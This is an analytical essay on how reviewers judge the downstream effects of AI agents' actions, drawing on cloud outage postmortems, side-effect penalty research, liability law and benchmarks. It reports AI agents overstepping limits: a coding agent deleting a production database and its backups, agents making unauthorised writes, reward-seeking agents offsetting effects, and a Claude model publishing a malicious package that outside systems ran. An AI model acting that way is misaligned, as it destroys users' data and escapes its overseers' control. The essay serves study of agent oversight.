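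This is a forecast, and Hochstein offers no figures on how often it might happen. But the mechanism is plausible because it resembles the one Farahbakhsh and colleagues found in metastable failures. Suppose the supplier company has an on-call agent that notices the twelve missing orders, reopens the accounts and restores the orders. The clean-up agent still has instructions to remove duplicates, so it closes the accounts again. Both agents are doing their jobs, but each round costs another 6,000 euros if the smart contract covers the restored orders.

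Requiring a person to approve each fix would break the loop, but it would also add the person's response time to the time to stop. Hochstein points out that agents can fix problems on their own only if they have permission to act without human intervention. The company would therefore have to give up prior review for the emergency actions that can't wait for it, when its systems are hardest to predict.

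## Outages in which automatic systems spread one change or fault

When a large online service fails, the company that runs it often publishes a postmortem, a report on what went wrong. Postmortems from Facebook, Google Cloud, AWS and Cloudflare describe outages in which automatic systems spread one change or fault across a region or the whole world. They explain what changed, what check the change passed, what spread it and how fast, and how long recovery took. It is harder to tell from them whether a reviewer with a wider view could have prevented the outage.

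None of the four reports lists an AI agent as a cause. But the automatic systems would have responded the same way if an agent had made the change, so the reports are useful evidence of the difficulties that reviewers of agents face.

### How each fault got past its check

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. Someone ran a command to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected every data centre. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool that checks such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

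An automatic rule then made the problem worse. Facebook's smaller sites host its DNS servers, which translate a web address into the numerical address of a machine. When one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet, because the lost contact is taken as a sign that its own connection is faulty. That is sensible when one site has a problem, but this time every site had lost contact. All the servers stopped advertising their locations at once, and nobody could find Facebook's services even though the DNS servers still worked. Like the rules in the supplier company, this one acted on a signal that no longer meant what its author had assumed.

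Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The release caused no problems because the faulty part of the code would run only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet.

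Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. The regional release of the code hadn't included data that would trigger the crash, and the policy change didn't go through regional stages.

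It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the policy change. Google's early account, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reposted, called it an "invalid automated quota update". The full report doesn't identify who or what made the change.

In the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, the fault arose entirely between automatic programs. It affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's DNS records. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. The failure then took four steps:

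1. One Enactor checked its plan, started applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, replaced the newer plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date.

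The old plan was active by then, so deleting it removed every machine's address from DynamoDB's main entry. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, and people had to repair them by hand.

The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the plan took effect. The finance reviewer's approval could become outdated in the same way if a colleague attached a thirteenth standing order before the update. AWS runs several Enactors so that DNS updates can continue if one fails, but this failure could not have happened with only one. This fits Sagan's argument that backups can create new risks.

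Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, it changed some database permissions. Users already had access to certain underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit, which also let them see descriptions of those tables. According to Cloudflare (2025), an existing query listed columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned duplicate columns from the underlying tables.

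The results of that query go into a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to detect bots. Cloudflare normally uses about 60 features, and its software accepts at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed.

Cloudflare generates this file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network so that it can react quickly to new kinds of bot. It was introducing the new permissions gradually, so a file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when a bad one followed.

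This pattern can mislead anyone who watches for problems after a change. Suppose 10% of the database has the new permissions and each file comes from a random part of it. The chance that three files in a row are good is 0.9³, or about 73%. Someone who watched those three files, which come five minutes apart, would probably conclude that the change was safe.

Some of the damage came through Cloudflare customers' own rules. An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. A reviewer of the permissions change could have predicted this only by knowing how customers used the scores.

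### Why recovery took longer than the repair

AWS restored DynamoDB's DNS records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. The outage continued until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the repair, because other automatic systems had responded to the original fault.

One of these systems manages the physical servers behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. It has to check in with each server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and without a lease the server can't accept new virtual machines. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. The timeouts continued after the outage that caused them had ended, as the retry storm did in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation.

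AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14, after several other attempts, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings had built up in the meantime. New virtual machines could start, but until 10:36 the backlog often kept them from connecting to anything.

The missing network settings then set off another automatic response. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among machines, and a health-checking system removes any machine that seems to have failed. This system tested new machines before their network settings arrived, so it sometimes removed healthy ones, restored them after the next check and then removed them again. The extra work slowed the health checks, which caused an automatic failover to take more capacity out of service. At 9:36, engineers fixed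 the connection errors by turning off the failover.

This failover and Facebook's DNS rule both remove parts that seem unhealthy, which helps only if enough healthy parts remain to do the work. When many parts seem unhealthy at once, removing them can do more damage than the original fault.

Google's recovery was much faster at first. Its engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had disabled the new code everywhere, using a switch that had come with it. But in one of Google's largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Waiting for random, increasing intervals between attempts would have spread out the load, but the programs didn't do this. Full recovery in that region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

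Cloudflare restored most traffic at 14:30 by distributing an older version of the file and restarting its software. Automatic retries and a backlog of login attempts then slowed its customer dashboard for most of the next hour. The last services returned to normal at 17:06.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely, and many of their usual diagnostic tools failed because they needed DNS. The company had to send people to the sites, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. After the network came back, engineers had to restore services gradually because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have damaged other systems. Facebook's report gives no duration, but ThousandEyes, which monitors internet connections, found that Facebook's services were down for more than seven hours.

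An outage can also hide the evidence people need to understand it. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page had gone down too, and some customers lost the monitoring they needed to see what was happening. Cloudflare's systems kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. Its status page also failed by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

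In the timing test for tight coupling, the time to stop an effect has to include the time spent working out what is wrong. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but stopping it took another three hours.

### What a wider view could have shown

| | Facebook, 2021 | Google Cloud, 2025 | AWS, 2025 | Cloudflare, 2025 |
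|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A command disconnected the backbone | A policy with blank fields | An old DNS plan replaced a newer one | Database permissions |
| Check it passed | An audit tool with a bug | A regional release of the code, without the data | A check that the plan was newer, by then out of date | A gradual rollout, during which bad files already spread |
| What spread it | DNS servers withdrew their routes | Worldwide copying of the database | A clean-up routine, then services that needed DynamoDB | A file sent to every machine |
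| How fast | "Very fast" | Seconds | Immediately | 15 to 23 minutes after the change |
| Recovery | Over 7 hours | 40 minutes to apply the fix; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region | 2 hours 37 minutes for DNS; 14½ hours in all | About 3 hours for most traffic; under 6 in all |
| Could a wider view have helped? | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not at the time | Yes, with a lot of searching |

The Cloudflare outage most resembles the supplier example. A reviewer could have read an accurate description of the change, that it made existing access explicit, and seen no danger. Three facts, each in a different place inside the company, would have revealed the danger: the query had no database filter, its results went into the bot file, and the software had a limit of 200 features. Even a reviewer with access to everything would have needed a reason to connect them. A trace listing every program that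 read the column descriptions would have been a good start.

The Google outage came from a combination of new code and new data, and someone who reviewed one might not have seen the other. A test that gave the new code a blank field would still have exposed the fault before release, even if nobody foresaw the policy change two weeks later.

Facebook's audit tool was itself a reviewer that applied fixed rules. If it had the right information and mishandled it, more information would not have helped. A second reviewer could have warned how bad a complete disconnection would be, but only if they understood the DNS rule and realised that the command might cause one.

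Reviewing actions one at a time would have been less likely to prevent the AWS outage than the others. Each program's action was reasonable on its own, and the harm depended on the timing. A graph of the rules could have shown that a delayed Enactor might restore an old plan and that the clean-up routine might then delete it. An engineer could use that warning to redesign the system, but a reviewer who saw it every time an Enactor applied a plan would soon start ignoring it.

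### PocketOS and its backups

The PocketOS incident of April 2026 did involve an AI agent, but the chain of effects was much shorter. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. The outage lasted 30 hours.

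The agent made one call to delete a storage volume, which is a virtual disk. Under the storage provider's documented rule, this also deleted the volume's backups, which an owner might expect to survive such a mistake.

The provider had documented this rule, just as Stripe documents that deleting a customer cancels the customer's subscriptions. A line on the approval screen saying "this also deletes all backups of the volume" would have been enough, so a reviewer wouldn't have needed access to another company's systems or a graph of hidden triggers. The warning would have had to appear before the call, because the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it.

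Reports differ on how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. The OECD's AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss but gives no final figure for what was permanently lost. The length of the outage doesn't show this either, since a company can resume work without all its old records.

### The American outages of November 2026

Over about a week starting on 12 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, air traffic control, several banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). A popular explanation soon emerged that AI models were finding security flaws so fast that organisations were rushing out patches which broke things.

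The pressure to patch was certainly real. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a count of about 1,400 flaws fixed in Microsoft's October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. But the evidence that hurried patches caused the outages varies from case to case:

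| Outage | Explanation on record | Link to hurried security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect in a July update, combined with extra load and lost capacity | Not shown; the update was over three months old |
| Air traffic control | A newly installed router malfunctioned, for unknown reasons | None shown |
| NSA's classified network | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to patching | Patching confirmed by an official; the role of haste and AI alleged |
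| Banks | Bank of America's chief executive blamed real-time security patching | Stated by one bank's chief executive; alleged for others |
| Apple | An internal update | Not shown |
| United Airlines | An internal system outage | Not shown |

Much of the coverage goes back to a *Washington Sun* article. It relied on three unnamed people who knew about private briefings that bank executives and the NSA gave members of Congress. Stanciuc notes that her outlet hadn't verified the report. Tangermann (2026) covered the same article under the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, which presents the allegation as a public admission.

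Named sources later supported part of the allegation. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and other sources traced the problem to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. The two accounts are compatible, since patching is a form of maintenance. People who spoke to DiMolfetta (2026) for *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* said the network seemed to be working again by 20 November.

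A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the banks' outages to botched patches. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches to real-time AI security patching. His explanation is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, but it is much less detailed than a postmortem and may not apply to other banks.

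Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, quote Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, as saying that the outages were distinct and had different causes, and that there was no evidence of an attack. Patches could still have played a role, because several organisations can make separate mistakes under the same pressure. But the air traffic failure makes it less likely that one explanation covers the whole week. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, attributes that failure to a new router at a small radar facility in Arkansas, though nobody yet knew whether the cause was faulty hardware, tampering or a mistake.

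Microsoft's outage is the best documented of the group. Information Age obtained the company's preliminary report for its article *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The report describes a July update to the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft's online services. Microsoft released the update over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that could make a server freeze when too many processes competed for the same resource.

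*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that testing missed the bug because Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores.

Two other events then exposed the defect. A fault in Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, caused it to switch automatically to the gateway that also carried email. An unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. When servers began to freeze, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, which made those servers more likely to freeze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

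Redirecting traffic made the outage worse because it increased the load on the remaining servers. If total traffic stays the same, losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each of the others by about 16%, and losing 80% raises it to five times the normal level. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate units to contain such failures, but another fault stopped the separation from working. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts this failed containment among the main causes.

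Recovery took around 24 hours. Restarted servers froze again as soon as waiting traffic reached them. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a recent change couldn't quickly undo one that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

This account doesn't fit the explanation that a hurried patch caused the outage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did say that month that AI was finding bugs so quickly that the company had to release fixes almost instantly, with less testing than before. But he blamed the outage itself on a latent bug and a "perfect storm" of events. A reviewer in July could have asked for load tests on newer machines, but couldn't have known that Teams would switch gateways in November while 14% of the servers were out of action.

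Where patches did cause outages, reviewers may well have faced the same difficulty as the finance reviewer. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." This describes the general problem well, but Shah was commenting from outside and gave no evidence of what reviewers at any bank or agency had seen. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance instead told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update. If he is right, showing reviewers more information would help only when they also had time to read it.

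Steinhauer also doubts that the disruption is a failure. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse. Attackers can look for the same flaws, so a reviewer who delays a patch to study its effects leaves the system exposed. The supplier accounts are an easier case because dealing with the duplicates could have waited another week.

### What postmortems leave out

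In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) attributed 11 of 55 public cloud incidents (20%) to the way systems interact rather than to a fault within one system. They then studied 120 similar failures in open-source software. The 20% figure gives a better idea of how common such failures are than a few famous outages can, and it suggests that testing each system separately would miss a substantial minority of serious incidents. It doesn't give the chance that a particular change will cause such a failure, because the sample included only incidents.

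To estimate that chance, a reviewer would also need to know about the changes that did no harm. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, and 500 of them alter data that it copies worldwide at once. If four changes cause outages and all four are among the 500, every postmortem will involve worldwide copying. But only 0.8% of the 500 changes cause outages, and blocking them all would hold up 496 harmless ones. At one file every five minutes, Cloudflare would produce about 105,000 bot files a year, and its report covers a single episode.

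Operators also tend to publish reports on failures that many customers notice. If the supplier company lost 6,000 euros and 40 sets of documents, it would have little reason to tell the public. Small chains of effects like this may be the most common result of agents' mistakes in ordinary offices, but few would appear in collections of postmortems.

Hindsight makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. A reader of Cloudflare's report knows from the start that the query's missing filter matters, but before the outage it was one detail among many, and no one had a reason to look at it. Even during the outage, when the network was visibly failing and they had full access to the systems, Cloudflare's engineers needed about two hours to become confident that the bot file was responsible. A reviewer who saw only a proposal to change permissions would have had far less information.

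The reports can also omit the detail that matters most for review. Facebook never identified the command, the audit tool or the bug, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company said it had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool lacked a fact about the network or had the fact and failed to use it. More information about the network might have prevented the outage only if the tool lacked that fact.

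Facebook also didn't report how many dangerous commands the tool had stopped before the outage. The outage would look the same whether the tool was a valuable check that had caught hundreds and failed once, or a check that Facebook relied on even though it had never worked.

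## Which downstream effects count as the agent's

Even if the finance reviewer had known everything that closing the 40 accounts would set off, they would still have had to decide which effects to count against the action. The agent itself changed 40 status fields, and other systems then made 64 more changes: 12 cancellations, 12 fees and 40 deletions.

There are three plausible answers to what the reviewer should count:

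- Direct change: only what the agent's own call altered.
- But-for: every effect that would not have happened but for the action.
- Foreseeability: every but-for effect that someone could reasonably have expected.

If only the direct change counts as the agent's, a reviewer can check it easily, because the call lists the 40 rows and nobody has to guess at other departments' rules. Each rule's owner also stays responsible for it, so if the ordering system cancels orders too readily, the ordering team should fix it. The hardest counterexample is an agent that uses a trigger on purpose. An agent without permission to cancel an order could close the supplier's account so that the webhook cancels the order, and only the change to one status field would count as the agent's.

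The but-for answer closes that gap because it counts every effect that wouldn't have happened without the agent's action, whichever system carried it out. That includes all 64 effects, but it also includes far too much. For example, a supplier might call about a missing order, and the employee who answers might miss her train and take a taxi that crashes. She would have been on the train if not for the closures, but no sensible reviewer would blame the crash on a database update.

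Foreseeability excludes the crash and still covers the deliberate use of a webhook. It also seems fair, since reviewers can act only on what they can expect. The hardest case for it is the supplier accounts themselves. The finance reviewer couldn't see the triggers, so none of the 64 effects would count, and the less a company told its reviewers, the less they would have to answer for. The result depends on whose foresight matters:

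| Effect | Direct change | But-for | Foreseeable to the finance reviewer | Foreseeable to someone who asked every system's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 closed accounts | Counts | Counts | Yes | Yes |
| 12 cancelled orders | Doesn't count | Counts | No | Yes |
| 6,000 euros in fees | Doesn't count | Counts | No | Yes |
| 40 deleted sets of documents | Doesn't count | Counts | No | Yes |
| The taxi crash | Doesn't count | Counts | No | No |

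### Counting only the agent's own changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) applies a version of the direct-change answer to office work. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes, or writes, that the user has authorised. After a run, a program marks each of the agent's successful writes that isn't on the list as a violation, except for a few routine bookkeeping writes. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the agent may not also comment on the linked internal ticket, even if the comment seems helpful.

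Eleven models made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, and a test of task success alone would have passed them despite the unauthorised writes. Many of the unauthorised writes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before writing. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write.

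The test measures whether the user authorised each of the agent's writes. It doesn't measure how much harm followed or count changes that other systems make in response. Even in the tasks labelled "cascade harm", the violation is an extra write by the agent, such as sending outside partners invitations that nobody asked for. In the supplier case, the agent would get a perfect score, because the employee had authorised all 40 of its writes.

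### Measuring effects against a baseline

To apply the but-for answer, a reviewer needs a baseline, the course of events without the action. The research on baselines began with agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted such agents to avoid unnecessary damage without a list of everything they must not break. At each step, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

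total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β scales the penalty for that deviation. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but will walk around a vase rather than break it.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes by itself. In one of the researchers' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. An eaten dish counts as damage because it differs from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. An agent at the supplier company would have a similar reason to stop colleagues from placing new orders.

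The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a simulation where a belt carries sushi to a customer, the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. The baseline fails in another simulation, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an unbroken vase counts as a deviation.

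Suppose the simulation lasts 20 steps and the penalty is 1 for each step at which the vase isn't as it would have been. An agent that takes the vase off at once and leaves it safe ends with 50 − 20 = 30. An agent that collects the reward and then puts the vase back ends with 50 − 5 = 45 if the vase breaks after five steps. The researchers call this offsetting, and their agents did it under several versions of the penalty. With the same incentive, the agent at the supplier company would reopen the 40 accounts as soon as the employee had marked the task as done.

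Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which assumes that the agent acted as it did until its latest step, then did nothing. Taking the vase off the belt brings a single penalty of 1. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it alone brings no further penalty and the agent ends with 49. Putting it back would be a new deviation from the baseline and would bring a new penalty.

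The researchers also had to choose d. They could have asked only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. They proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all possible states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach x from s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the average loss of options compared with the baseline.

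A supplier account can be open or closed, and its documents can exist or be deleted, which makes four possible states. The agent can change the account's status freely, and it can delete documents but not restore them. If the account is closed but the documents still exist, the agent can still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0, which matches "can be set back" on the reviewer's screen. Once the documents are deleted, the agent can reach only two of the four states, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

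Each additional loss adds less to the penalty. Deleting the documents of k accounts makes 1 − (1/2)ᵏ of all states unreachable, which is 50% for one account, 75% for two and 99.9% for ten. Deleting the documents of 40 accounts would therefore score barely worse than deleting those of ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would help if someone could choose sensible weights.

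In their experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. But the experiments used tiny grid worlds, and the researchers computed the penalty using a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which the finance reviewer doesn't have.

### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, so it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later. One step after the agent acts, the vase is still whole, as it would have been anyway, so there is no penalty. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, because it was already on the belt. The agent is therefore never penalized for the breakage.

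The nightly job works the same way. If the agent closes the accounts at 15:00, the documents still exist at 15:01, just as they would if the accounts were still open. By 01:59 the accounts have been closed for almost eleven hours, and the documents will be deleted unless someone intervenes.

The remedy is to project both futures from 15:00, one with the accounts closed and one with them open, with the agent taking no further action in either. At 02:00 the job deletes 40 sets of documents in the first future and none in the second. The agent didn't cause the job to run, since it would have run anyway, but the agent did change the data the job ran on. If 15 other accounts were also due for deletion that night, the job would delete 55 sets with the closure and 15 without it, and the difference of 40 would count against the action.

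How far ahead the comparison goes also matters. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues included every later step but gave each one less weight than the step before. If each step is an hour and the weight falls by 10% each time, a permanent loss that begins after eleven hours counts for 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, of an immediate one, and a loss that begins when a monthly job runs would count for almost nothing.

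A stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to repair damage, even with both futures rolled forward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent takes the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An agent that had closed the supplier accounts would likewise gain nothing by copying the documents somewhere safe before 02:00. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start, which brings back the incentive to return the first vase to the belt.

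Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on what the effect is. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase on the belt was the goal of the task. They considered the problem unsolved, but suggest one possible approach, which is to map causes and effects, then stop the agent from undoing the consequences of its goal while letting it undo anything else. At the supplier company, this would stop the agent from reopening the duplicates it was meant to close but let it restore the lost documents.

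They also question the assumption that the agent does nothing after the action under review. On that assumption, an agent that jumps can never plan its landing. Suppose the agent intends to close the accounts at 15:00 and move their documents to the original accounts at 16:00. A forecast that assumes the agent stops after the closure would include 40 deletions that the full plan avoids. A reviewer could assess the whole plan instead, but would then rely on the agent to finish it.

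Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures each action against a safe default that a contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The charge for an action is the risk of loss if the agent goes ahead, minus the risk if it takes the default. Because the default is fixed, the operator can't see the charge and then switch to a riskier default to lower it. For the supplier accounts, the default could be to list the proposed closures without changing anything.

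None of this excludes the taxi crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small changes have large and unpredictable results, almost any action leads to a very different future from the baseline. A strong penalty for departing from the baseline stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one allows real harm. They discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. Closing supplier accounts hardly changes the chance of a taxi crash, but it makes the twelve cancellations almost certain. Comparing probabilities brings the but-for answer close to foreseeability, since an effect counts only if someone with the right facts could have predicted that the action would make it more likely.

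### What the law counts

English courts usually start from the but-for test and then limit it. One limit is the intervening cause, a later event that breaks the link between an act and the harm. Someone else's free and deliberate choice is more likely to break that link than a predictable reaction is. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lit firework into a covered market. Two people threw it onward to protect themselves and the goods nearby, and it put out another man's eye. The court held the first thrower liable. Nobody makes a choice when a webhook fires, so its owner's standing rule would be a weak reason to treat the cancelled orders as someone else's act.

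The other limit is foreseeability. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour and caught fire during welding. The judges held that the company in charge of the ship was not liable for the fire damage, because it could not reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water. The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, which can be more than the defendant foresaw. A company could not rely on its finance reviewer's ignorance if a reasonable company would have asked the ordering team.

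In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how existing English law applies to unintended harm caused by AI. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement isn't binding. Freshfields, another law firm, says contracts will generally determine who is liable within an AI supply chain. Where no contract applies, negligence will often depend on duty, breach, causation and foreseeability, and the outcome will depend heavily on the facts. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

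The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It defines these as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this causal link with a but-for test, under which the incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

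A human decision between an AI system's output and the harm doesn't break the causal link. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, and the patient is harmed. The guidance also sets a foreseeability limit, which applies to how people use the system, not to the harm that follows. The guidance covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not users' unexpected errors.

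The supplier accounts would probably fall outside the reporting duty. An agent that tidies a supplier database is unlikely to count as high-risk, and there was probably no "incident or malfunctioning", because the agent did what the employee asked.

### Two approvals that cause harm only together

Suppose the nightly job skips any account with a legal hold, which marks documents the company must keep for a court case. On Monday an agent asks to lift the holds on 40 accounts because the case is over. The accounts are open, so the job would skip them even without the holds, and a reviewer approves. On Tuesday another agent asks to close the same accounts. A different reviewer believes the holds are still in place and approves that too. At 02:00 the job deletes the documents for all 40 accounts, because they are now closed and have no holds.

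Neither agent's direct change deleted anything. Under the but-for test, each action caused all 40 losses, because the documents would still exist if either action had not happened. Adding up the losses attributed to each action therefore gives 80, although only 40 occurred. Foreseeability depends on whether Tuesday's reviewer should have checked the holds.

The company could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the 40 losses between the two actions so that the shares add up to the total. Each action's share is the average number of losses it adds across all the orders in which the actions could have happened. Whichever action comes second adds all 40, so lifting the holds and closing the accounts each get 20.

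In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later decisions from the part that passes through changes in the surroundings. They then use the Shapley value to divide up the first part. In one simulated hospital case, treatment failed, but a different choice at one step would have given it an 82% chance of success. They attribute about 46% of that gain to how the clinician and an AI assistant would have responded afterwards, and 54% to the change in the patient's condition. The method requires a causal model of the whole situation, including how each agent would react, and few companies have one.

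A reviewer deciding in advance needs to know what the action would add to everything that has already happened. By Tuesday the holds are gone, so closing the accounts would lose all 40 sets. Equal shares would therefore mislead Tuesday's reviewer, though they may be a fair way to assign blame on Wednesday.

Chen builds that principle into a formula. A company keeps a running total of exposure, E, and charges each action for the increase it causes:

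charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

Here ΔE is what the action adds and Φ converts a total into a charge. When the charges are added up, everything cancels except the terms for the starting and final totals, so an agent can't make a large action look small by splitting it up. Suppose Φ is the square of the number of closed accounts. The charge for closing 40 at once is 1,600. If the agent closes them in two batches of 20, the charges are 400 and 1,200, which also add up to 1,600. A reviewer who judged each batch by itself would charge 400 twice, for a total of only 800.

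Chen's proof applies only where the company records every relevant action before it judges the next one. If the legal team counts only lifted holds and the finance team counts only closed accounts, neither total shows the danger, and both actions appear to add no risk.

### A package that ran on outside systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case in which a Claude model published a malicious software package in a public registry. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

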